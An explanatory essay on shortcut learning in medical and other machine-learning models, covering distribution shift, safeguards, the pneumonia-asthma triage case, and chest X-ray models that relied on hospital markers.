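# When a model that is partly right for the wrong reasons can still be deployed safely

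## What it means to be right for the wrong reasons, and what can be done about it

When an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cow in a field as "cow", it may have done so by detecting the grass. Cows in training photographs mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts the label well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that do well on ordinary pictures of cows but fail on a cow standing on a beach.

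Grass in this example is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't part of what the developers want the model to detect. Medical images contain many shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, hospital routines and unbalanced patient demographics among their sources. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, add treatment devices, which appear mostly in images of people who already have the disease. A model that relies on such a cue can still be right most of the time. People disagree about whether a hospital, a carmaker or an airline may use such a model anyway, and with what precautions.

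### How a model comes to rely on a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues trained a neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training image, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had been sorting the images by position. A rule based on shape would also have fitted the training images, as would one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing the network on more images with the same layout would not have shown which rule it was using.

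A high test score is weaker evidence than it seems that a model is right for the right reasons. Developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test.

Training rewards whatever predicts the label, and a shortcut is often easier to learn than the features that matter. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to organise the field's vocabulary, adds that the shortcut can also be less noisy than those features. It also explains one of the older names for the problem, "Clever Hans behaviour", which refers to a horse that appeared to understand human language but was responding to the questioner's face.

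The survey distinguishes a spurious correlation from a shortcut. A spurious correlation is a link in the data between the answer and a feature irrelevant to the task. It becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, where waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do. Others come from data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature.

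The presence of a cue does not prove that a model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of 705 studies, makes this point about hospitals and scanners. Researchers can often identify the hospital from a model's internal data, but that alone does not show that the hospital affects the diagnosis. Stronger evidence comes from altering the cue while keeping the medical content the same, then checking whether the output changes.

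Rubio, Bello and colleagues ran that kind of test on detectors of faked speech in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026). In the benchmark recordings, genuine and faked clips differed in the stretches without speech. The researchers added four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of each clip, leaving the voice unchanged. For one model, the cost of its errors rose more than fortyfold, though from a very low base.

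### Non-causal, unstable and irrelevant

People may object to a shortcut for any of three reasons, and one of these can apply to a feature even if the others don't.

A non-causal feature neither causes the outcome nor results from it, but is linked to it only through something else. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. The correlation between the two is dependable, so a model could use night-time brightness to predict the tides reasonably well, even though lighting up a beach would not change them.

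Causation is a minor concern in the research literature. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found 12 that framed the problem in causal terms. The more common objections were that the correlation would not carry over to new data (126 papers) and that it was irrelevant to the task (104). Some papers made both.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) calls a feature stable if the probability of each answer, given that feature, is the same in every setting, and unstable otherwise. A setting might be a hospital, a city or a year. With Y for the answer, X for the feature and E for the setting, a feature is stable if P(Y | X, E) = P(Y | X).

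In an example from *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, a model must sort handwritten digits into low (0–4) and high (5–9). The digit's shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in every setting. Colour is more informative than shape in training, but its link to the answer changes in other settings. The paper proves that a model can sometimes do better than if a cautious developer had discarded colour. It can use its shape-based answers to relearn what colour means in the new setting, without being given correct labels. The proof requires that shape and colour carry no information about each other once the answer and the setting are fixed, which is a demanding condition for real images.

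Whether a feature is relevant depends on what people want the model to do. If the task is to classify a bird by its body, the water behind it is irrelevant. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the water matters and the body becomes a distraction when the task is to classify the bird's habitat from the same photographs.

A relevant feature can also be unstable, because what it indicates can change over time. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) mentions a patchy haze on chest X-rays, a real sign of lung disease that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

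Dropping every feature that is not a cause of the outcome does not reliably make a model more stable. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used only causes with models that used every available feature, across 16 prediction tasks that included diabetes, hospital mortality and poverty. The models with every feature were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the original setting and in new ones. In theory, using only causes has an advantage only in the worst case, and the researchers' own simulations suggest that the shift has to be strong before the advantage appears. Their data were also tables of facts about people, and a pixel pattern in an X-ray may well behave differently. The result is therefore better evidence against a general rule of using only causes than for trusting any particular shortcut.

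Chest drains show why the terms need care. Doctors insert a drain, a tube that lets air out of the chest, after a lung has collapsed. The drain is therefore an effect of the condition (an "anti-causal" feature), so it is not non-causal in the strict sense. It is still a shortcut for a model that is supposed to find collapsed lungs, because the patients who most need the model have not been treated yet and so have no drain.

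### What can change between one setting and another

Three measures of accuracy are common in this field. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

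All three depend on the data behind them. A system's deployment distribution is the mix of inputs and correct answers it encounters in use. A distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the one in training or testing. Dombrowski and colleagues classify shifts by which part of the mix has changed.

- **The inputs change.** A hospital buys a new scanner, or its patients get older. The images look different, but any given image still means what it meant before. The technical name is covariate shift.
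- **The condition becomes more or less common.** People with it look as they did, and so do people without it. Sensitivity and specificity hold steady under this prevalence shift, while the meaning of an alarm changes. Take a model with 90% for both: if half the patients have the condition, 90% of its alarms are correct, and if one patient in twenty has it, only 32% are.
- **The relation between cue and answer changes.** The same input now goes with a different answer, as with the haze that came to mean COVID-19. This is concept shift.

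Real shifts often combine these. Rubio and colleagues also distinguish shifts that harm almost any model from shifts that harm models relying on a cue whose link to the answer has broken. A noisy phone line, for instance, degrades almost any speech model, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the model learned the wrong thing.

A worked example makes the effect of a shortcut easier to see. Researchers have found real detectors that rely on drains, but the figures here are invented. Suppose a detector finds 95% of collapsed lungs in patients who have a drain and 50% in patients who do not. Let q be the share of patients with a collapsed lung who have a drain. Then

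sensitivity = 0.95q + 0.50(1 − q) = 0.50 + 0.45q.

The same detector finds 86% of collapsed lungs in a hospital where q is 0.8 and 59% in one where q is 0.2. A developer who tested it only at the first hospital would have reported 86% in good faith, and that total would have hidden the 50% detection rate among untreated patients.

*Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (Kooi, 2022) includes a similar calculation for scanners. A model finds every case on manufacturer A's machines and half the cases on manufacturer B's. Its sensitivity is 95% if 90% of the scans come from A, and 55% if 90% come from B (the tutorial mistakenly gives 54%). Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. It can arise whenever a model does better on some kinds of patient or machine than on others, even if the model uses no shortcut. Shortcuts are one cause of such gaps, and a dangerous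 one, because the easy cases may be the ones that doctors have already dealt with.

### The safeguards

Developers or regulators can limit the conditions under which a system may be used. These limits are called the intended use in medicine and the operational design domain in the car industry. They might specify the type of scanner, the group of patients, or the weather and kind of road. Such limits help if the model's shortcut holds within them and someone enforces them.

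A related measure is to keep the cue away from the model, by masking part of the image or altering what the model retains. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes one such attempt on tissue images. The AUC for predicting an image's hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. According to the review, such a small loss shouldn't be expected everywhere. Scanner and hospital can also correlate with how severe or visible a disease is, so removing every trace of them may remove useful information.

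A **shift monitor** compares incoming data with reference data and raises an alarm when they differ. An image has too many pixels to compare one by one, so a typical monitor first reduces each image to a short list of numbers. It then uses a statistical test to check whether the new and reference batches plausibly come from the same source. Comparing the model's answers with the truth would be more direct, but in clinics the truth is often unavailable or arrives late. Dombrowski and colleagues recommend remeasuring the model's accuracy after an alarm, and retraining the model or taking other action if accuracy has dropped.

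The changes a monitor can detect depend on what it compares. In the invented detector example, suppose that 10% of X-rays show a collapsed lung and that 1% of the rest show a drain. With q at 0.8, drains appear in 8.9% of all X-rays. If q falls to 0.2 and nothing else changes, that figure drops to 2.9%, and a monitor that counts drains can detect the change. But suppose drains also become more common among patients without a collapse, rising from 1% to about 7.7%. The overall figure is then 8.9% again, so the monitor detects no change, even though the chance that a patient with a drain has a collapsed lung has fallen from 90% to 22%.

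Selective prediction works case by case, whereas a monitor judges a stream of data. The model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise declines. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and developers hope it also lowers the error rate among the remaining answers. This depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which a shortcut can prevent. For example, a model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs may confidently answer "no collapse" when a patient with a collapsed lung has no drain.

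A fallback has to take over when the model declines or an alarm sounds. It may be a person, a simpler controller or a safe stop, such as a car pulling over. It has to work in the conditions that triggered it and be available in time. A radiologist can usually take an extra hour over an image, but the fallback for an aircraft on a runway has only seconds to take over.

### Two views of such a model

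The strict view is that a model known to rely on a shortcut should not be used when the stakes are high. People who hold this view want developers to remove the reliance or replace the model, and would not accept a monitor or a fallback instead.

The conditional view is that people may use such a model where they have shown that the shortcut holds and where a safeguard would catch the shortcut's failure in time. People who hold this view judge the model together with its setting and safeguards, so they could approve it in one hospital and refuse it in another.

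## The pneumonia risk model that was held back

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, but the researchers decided they were too risky to use on real patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained that decision, and other researchers have since drawn quite different lessons from it.

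On one of the project's datasets, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. On another dataset, the networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher. The researchers chose logistic regression.

### The asthma rule

The warning came from a less accurate model that produced readable if-then rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rule described the records correctly because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Untreated, they are much more likely to die.

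Because the networks had trained on the same kind of records, the researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have repaired it in any of several ways that Caruana and colleagues list, such as deleting the asthma column or retraining without asthma patients. But they could not look inside the networks for other patterns of the same sort. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received more aggressive treatment, in which case a network might have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

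Asthma has two causal effects on a pneumonia patient's risk of death. It makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also leads doctors to provide intensive care, which makes death less likely. In the records, the effect of the care outweighed the effect of the disease. A developer who allowed only causes of death into the model would probably have included asthma, and the model would still have had a problem because asthma's link to death depends on how doctors treat patients who have it.

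### What happens when a hospital acts on the prediction

The records show how often patients died under the care hospitals gave them, but a doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know how often such patients would die at home. Nastl and Hardt, who discuss the case in an appendix, point out that the original project treated a very low risk in hospital as a sign of a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthma patients.

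Suppose for illustration that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die when they get intensive care and 20% die at home. A hospital trains a model on its own records and sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%. The model predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients, which is correct for the intensive care they have been getting. The hospital therefore sends them home, and 200 of every thousand die instead of 50.

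A model that relies on a hospital's marker on an X-ray tends to fail at other hospitals. The pneumonia model could fail even in the hospital that supplied its training data, once staff began to act on its predictions. This is a concept shift, as described in the previous section, caused by using the model.

Most of the usual safeguards would miss the model's underestimate of risk for patients with asthma. The same kinds of patient would keep arriving with the same symptoms, so a monitor that compares inputs would detect no shift. A confidence threshold would not help much, because the records consistently support the low estimate. Counting deaths would reveal the problem, but only after patients had died. A model retrained on the new records would then rate asthma as dangerous, and the hospital would go back to admitting these patients. Their death rate would fall, and a later round of retraining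 could bring the original mistake back.

A hospital could still reasonably use the asthma pattern to forecast how many of its pneumonia patients would die next winter if their care didn't change, because the forecast would not affect the treatment that makes the pattern true. The same model could be dangerous for triage, where its predictions could change that treatment.

### The case for refusing

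Caruana (2017) asked a lecture audience to imagine a model trained on a million patients and thousands of good clinical features, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data. Caruana took the strict view that this model was not safe to use, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it.

One reason is that finding one shortcut suggests there are others. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a model that people can read. It has a curve for each feature, showing how predicted risk changes with that feature, and adds the curves together with ten terms for pairs of features. The model again treated asthma as protective. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the original project had not recognised. The researchers suspected the same explanation, that these patients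 received earlier care and more of it.

The curves also showed that the model relied on doctors' habits. It predicted a lower risk for patients who had no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can point to kidney damage. Doctors probably do not order the test for people who look healthy, so a missing result reflects the doctor's impression of the patient. If a hospital started testing everyone, that information would be lost. The fear that the networks contained other dangerous patterns therefore seems justified, although nobody has shown what those particular networks had learned.

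Another reason concerns what hospitals owe patients. An AUC measures performance across all patients, but the harm in this case would have fallen on people with asthma. If one of them asked why the hospital was sending her home, the true answer would be that people like her usually survived after intensive care, which is a reason to admit her. Any doctor who knew the basis of the recommendation would reject it, but neither she nor the doctor can object to a basis that nobody can see. On the strict view, better average performance does not entitle a hospital to expose her to that risk.

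Refusing an accurate model can also harm patients. Caruana and colleagues note that hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems, so admitting someone who would have been safe at home can harm them. In this case, choosing a readable model sacrificed little accuracy. The readable model with pairs of features had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for random forests, a standard method that is hard to interpret, and 0.843 for logistic regression. But the networks had led by only 0.02 on this dataset, so the result is weak evidence about the dataset where they led by 0.09, and even weaker evidence about images.

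Readability does not correct a model by itself. The readable model learned the same asthma pattern as the others, and an expert had to notice that it was wrong. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as if it made no difference, which understates the danger of treating these patients at home. Choosing a better value requires outside knowledge of how asthma patients fare without intensive care. The records contain little about that because hospitals rarely leave these patients without it.

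### When relying on a cue must add error

There is also a mathematical argument for removing shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives it, though the paper's subject is predicting which algorithm will do best on an optimisation problem. It splits a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none.

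Let h be the model's prediction and y the right answer. Let h̄ be the prediction averaged over the spurious part while the core part stays fixed. With E for the average over the deployment distribution,

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The left side is the model's squared error. On the right, E[(h̄ − y)²] is the error of the averaged predictor, and E[(h − h̄)²] is the variation that the spurious part causes in the predictions. Because that variation cannot be negative, a model that relies on the spurious part has a larger error than the same model with the reliance averaged away.

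To derive this, we write h − y as (h̄ − y) + (h − h̄), square it, and take the expectation. This gives two squared terms and a cross term, 2E[(h̄ − y)(h − h̄)]. Once the core part is fixed, the spurious part is independent of y, so the two brackets vary independently. The cross term is then zero because h − h̄ averages to zero.

The argument assumes that, in deployment, the spurious part gives no information about the answer beyond what the core part gives. Without this condition, the cross term remains and equals −2E[Cov(h, y | core)]. The covariance measures how much the prediction and the answer vary together when the core part is fixed. If its average is more than half the variation E[(h − h̄)²], relying on the spurious part reduces the error.

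In an invented example, the core features put a group of patients at a 10% risk of death. A cue divides the group into equal halves, and the model predicts 5% for one half and 15% for the other. A model that ignored the cue and predicted 10% for everyone would have a squared error of 0.0900 in all the situations below.

| What the cue means in deployment | True risk in the two halves | Squared error of the model that uses it |
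|---|---|---|
| The same as in training | 5% and 15% | 0.0875 |
| Nothing | 10% and 10% | 0.0925 |
| The opposite | 15% and 5% | 0.0975 |

The theorem covers only the middle row. In the top row, discarding the cue makes the model worse. The asthma case resembles the bottom row, because after the hospital changes its care, asthma still predicts death but in the opposite direction. This makes the damage larger than the theorem's formula gives. Squared error also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, while a doctor would much rather admit a healthy patient than send a dying one home.

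Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own experiment. They studied two optimisation algorithms that respond only to the order of the values they find, not their size. A model used 59 features of the problem to predict which algorithm would win, and 23 of those features also reflected the size of the values. The researchers then stretched the values without changing their order. Both algorithms behaved exactly as before, but the share of variation that the model explained fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to the other 36 features stayed at 0.45. The 23 features also carried information that survived the stretching, so the researchers apply their theorem only to the information that did not.

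Those numbers support both views. Under the stretching, the restricted model was clearly better. On the original problems, it explained about half as much as the model with the shortcut, so a user who was sure to face only those problems would have done much worse with it.

### Causes alone against every feature

Nastl and Hardt's comparison is the largest piece of evidence here on how often such cues lose their meaning in practice. Models that used every feature beat models that used only causal features on all 16 tasks.

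The researchers sorted the features by hand, using medical and social research. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly influenced the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome influenced it. A wider set, which they called arguably causal, added features whose influence was only plausible or ran both ways. For diabetes, education and past smoking were causal and obesity was arguably causal. High blood pressure was in neither set because it was an effect of the disease. For each task, the researchers kept one setting out of training, such as patients with a different type of insurance. They trained about 42,000 models, picked the most accurate of each kind in the original setting, and compared their accuracy in the held-out one.

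In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models with only causal features often did little more than predict the more common answer every time. Five tasks included features that were effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting in all five. Because they might have misclassified some features, the researchers also trained hundreds of thousands of models on altered and random selections of features. Hardly any selection beat the full set, and nearly all the exceptions were in a task about schoolchildren's answers to exercises.

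The result supports relying on shortcuts less strongly than it first appears to. The causal sets were tiny in some tasks, with 5 features out of 7,491 for deaths in hospital, so those models lacked a lot of ordinary information as well as shortcuts. Models using the arguably causal sets did much better. In *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues tested the same three kinds of feature set. In new settings, a method based on decision trees was 69.9% accurate with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. Nearly all of the gain came from features that may well be causes. This is a good reason not to discard a feature merely because its causal role is uncertain, but it gives little support for keeping a cue that is plainly irrelevant.

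Reddy and colleagues attribute the advantage of extra features to hidden factors that differ between settings and affect both the inputs and the outcome. A feature that has no causal effect can still help if it carries information about a hidden factor. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports a similar pattern in medical data. It presents a model that uses only direct causes and is, in theory, the safest in the worst case, but a version that used every variable did even better in the tests.

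Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the benchmarks hardly tested the danger that causal methods guard against. They examined three of the datasets on which the full feature set had its largest lead. Many features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data, had a relationship to the outcome that changed a lot between settings, while for many non-causal features it barely changed.

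They then simulated data with one causal feature and several non-causal ones. When the non-causal links stayed as they were in training, the model with every feature performed best. When the researchers reversed those links, the model with only the causal feature performed best. So Nastl and Hardt's finding seems to hold where the non-causal links are stable, which someone has to check for each use. Nastl and Hardt themselves name predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a task where causal methods may prove useful.

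### Relearning an unstable cue

The paper with the coloured digits, *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, describes how a model can relearn a cue whose meaning has changed. First, a model that uses only stable features gives every case in the new setting a provisional label. Some of these labels are wrong, but the model's own probabilities provide an estimate of its error rates. A second model then learns to predict the provisional labels from the unstable feature alone, and a correction based on the estimated error rates removes the effect of the wrong labels.

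Let a be the accuracy of the provisional labels on true positives and b their accuracy on true negatives. Among cases with a particular value of the unstable feature, let r be the share with a positive provisional label. The true share of positives is then

(r + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

In the digits example, let "high" be the positive answer. If the labels based on shape are right 75% of the time for both high and low digits, and 70% of the red digits in the new setting get the label "high", then the true share of red digits that are high is (0.70 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.90. Red is therefore a stronger clue than shape, even though all the information about red came from shape. A last step combines the two models' probabilities and adjusts for how common each answer is.

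In one artificial dataset, the unstable cue agreed with the answer 95% and 70% of the time in the two training settings, but only 10% of the time in the new setting. Ordinary training gave 10% accuracy in the new setting. The stable feature alone gave 75%, and the full method gave 89%, close to the best possible 90%. On ordinary pictures, the method gained only a few percentage points. On finding tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, it did about as well as well-tuned competing methods.

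The proof requires that the stable feature predict the answer at least a little better than chance and that the stable model's probabilities be accurate. It also requires that the two features be independent once the answer is known, because the correction assumes a single error rate. Without that independence, the provisional labels may be wrong more often for some values of the cue than for others.

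*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* gives an example in which separate learning fails altogether. Each of two features is 0 or 1 at random, and the answer is 1 when they differ. Together they determine the answer, but neither predicts it alone, so the procedure has nothing to learn from. The method can still work when the condition is violated. In another artificial dataset, the stable feature influenced the unstable one directly, and the method reached 89% accuracy.

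The condition looks doubtful for pneumonia triage, because asthma affects both wheezing and breathing rate, which were among the 46 features. A more basic problem is that the method infers what the cue means in a new setting from the inputs there and from a link it assumes has not changed. When a hospital starts sending asthma patients home, they arrive with the same signs as before, so the method would return the same low estimate while more of them died. Because the link between those other signs and death also came from patients in hospital, it may change as well, which may leave the method with no stable feature to start from.

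### Reliability without reasons

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to demand that a model be understood. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) discusses the old requirement that medical software justify its advice by causal relationships and the principles of the field, and argues that tested reliability can be enough without such understanding. Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a similar position in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*. Medicine has a precedent in aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Plausible explanations have also often led doctors to treatments that later failed in trials.

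Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer critics who call the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot, and that this preference gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. Their argument does not establish the stricter view that nobody should ever use uninterpretable ones.

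The pneumonia case suggests a stronger answer, which is that no test had measured what happens when doctors follow the networks' advice. A drug trial measures what happens when doctors give the drug, but the networks' AUC measured how well they ranked patients whom hospitals had already treated. So London's argument, applied with care, would not have justified using the networks either. Running them silently alongside the doctors would not have provided the missing evidence, because asthma patients would still have received intensive care and the predictions of low risk would still have looked correct.

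Only a trial in which the predictions changed patients' care could have settled the matter. The project had planned one, but the researchers kept the networks out of it because the patients would have carried the risk. Someone who puts reliability first can reply that drug trials also carry unknown risks, which doctors manage by limiting exposure. A hospital could have sent a patient home only when the network and a doctor, deciding separately, both judged it safe. That rule would have protected asthma patients even if nobody had discovered the asthma pattern. But it would also have kept in hospital everyone doctors already admitted, and the project's purpose was to reduce those admissions.

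## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The pneumonia researchers could spot the asthma pattern because asthma was a column in a table. An X-ray has only pixels, and a model can use anything that leaves a trace in them as a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed that the hospital leaves such a trace. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

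A neural network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could also identify the hospital without it. The researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of these were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspect this is due to small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

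### A score that no single hospital would see

Knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia if one hospital has far more of it. The rate was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% in the NIH images. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels also differed, because the Mount Sinai data counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

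Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Within each training hospital, its AUC was lower than in Indiana, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

The pooled figure is higher because an AUC compares pairs of patients, one with the condition and one without. If the test images had the same pneumonia rates as the full collection, about 73% of those comparisons would pair a Mount Sinai patient who had pneumonia with an NIH patient who did not. Knowing the hospital would be enough to rank all of those pairs correctly. When the researchers ranked the images only by hospital, the AUC was 0.861. Comparing patients from different hospitals doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, because all her patients are there.

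With the threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases in each test, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled data, 55% of those at Mount Sinai and 77% of those at the NIH.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built five training sets that differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The overall rate was always 5%.

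| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted whether an image showed pneumonia, the better the networks did on the pooled test and the worse they did in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

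The network trained on all the data from both hospitals is a harder case for the strict view. Within each hospital, it did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone (AUC 0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 against 0.750 at the NIH). In Indiana it had the highest AUC of the three. This is probably because recognising a hospital raises or lowers the scores of all its patients together, which leaves their ranking unchanged. That shift can still put many patients on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. The shortcut here seems mainly to have inflated the reported accuracy, which a hospital would have discovered by testing the network on its own patients.

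### COVID-19 detectors without a home hospital

Early in the pandemic, many research groups published networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar detectors on the same kind of data. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted perfectly whether an image was positive.

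DeGrave and colleagues found that the detectors had an AUC of 0.995 on new images from the same sources as their training data, but only 0.70 on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Detectors trained on the Spanish images did little better, with an AUC of 0.992 on Spanish images and 0.76 on images from the original sources. Although the Spanish images came from one region, the negatives were from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

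The researchers looked for the cues with heatmaps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction. They also trained a second network to redraw negative images so that they looked positive, and vice versa. Both methods pointed to the lungs, which suggests that the detectors had learned something about the disease. Both also pointed to side markers and the edges of the image. The heatmaps highlighted arrows that authors had added to their figures, and the position of the shoulders.

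Next, the researchers edited images directly, in one case swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half for the negative image. For the positive image it fell only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so that prediction must have relied on other features. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

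This probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of these detectors was probably rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one published model had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### How researchers find out what a model relies on

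Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues write in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* that most studies of machine learning in medical imaging do not test for shortcuts or report on them. Researchers can test for shortcuts in several ways, but each method can miss some.

**Testing on outside data** is the simplest check. A large fall in accuracy may mean the model was recognising the hospital, but it can have other causes. For example, scientific papers may print unusually clear cases of COVID-19, while a patient with a positive laboratory test may have normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues tested this explanation by counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, and the fall in accuracy remained.

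A model can also pass an outside test because its shortcut works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, so some of the remaining 0.70 may have come from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues give the example of portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to move. A model that treated a portable scan as a sign of pneumonia might do well in hospitals everywhere while giving doctors little information.

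**Altering the cue**, as in the marker swap, gives stronger evidence, but someone has to suspect the cue first. A slight difference in sharpness is also harder to swap than a metal token. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each built to detect one such property. They could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and by contrast in COVIDx, a collection computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method finds shortcuts available in a dataset but doesn't show whether a particular diagnostic model uses them.

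Masking requires knowing which part of the image matters, but not which cue the model might be using. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find five conditions on chest X-rays from Spain. They trained some on whole images, some on only the lungs, and some on everything except the lungs. Even when a box covered the lungs in both training and testing, the AUC was at least 0.74 for every condition. Networks trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs.

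Some of this success could have been legitimate, because an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs can show outside the masked area. To check this, the researchers gave masked images to a radiology resident. The resident found only 2 of the 35 conditions present in images without lungs, so the networks were evidently using something that a doctor would not.

The same researchers then tested networks for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose by looking at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. This time, as one would hope, the AUC was higher with only the disc visible (0.78) than with the disc hidden (0.58, or 0.44 when a box also hid its outline).

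The glaucoma networks may still have used a shortcut, the size of the disc. Doctors compare the hollow in the middle of the disc with the whole disc, and disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0, apparently because the network was responding to size. The larger opening also exposed a rim of surrounding tissue, so the test does not prove that a network shown whole images would judge by disc size. But it does show that masking can fail to detect a shortcut inside the relevant part of the image. A heatmap would not reveal the shortcut either, because it would correctly highlight the disc.

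Sourget and colleagues' results on American X-rays also complicate outside testing. The networks trained without lungs were close to chance, as one would expect if they relied on local shortcuts. But the networks trained on lungs alone were often close to chance too, so hiding everything except the relevant organ did not make them reliable elsewhere.

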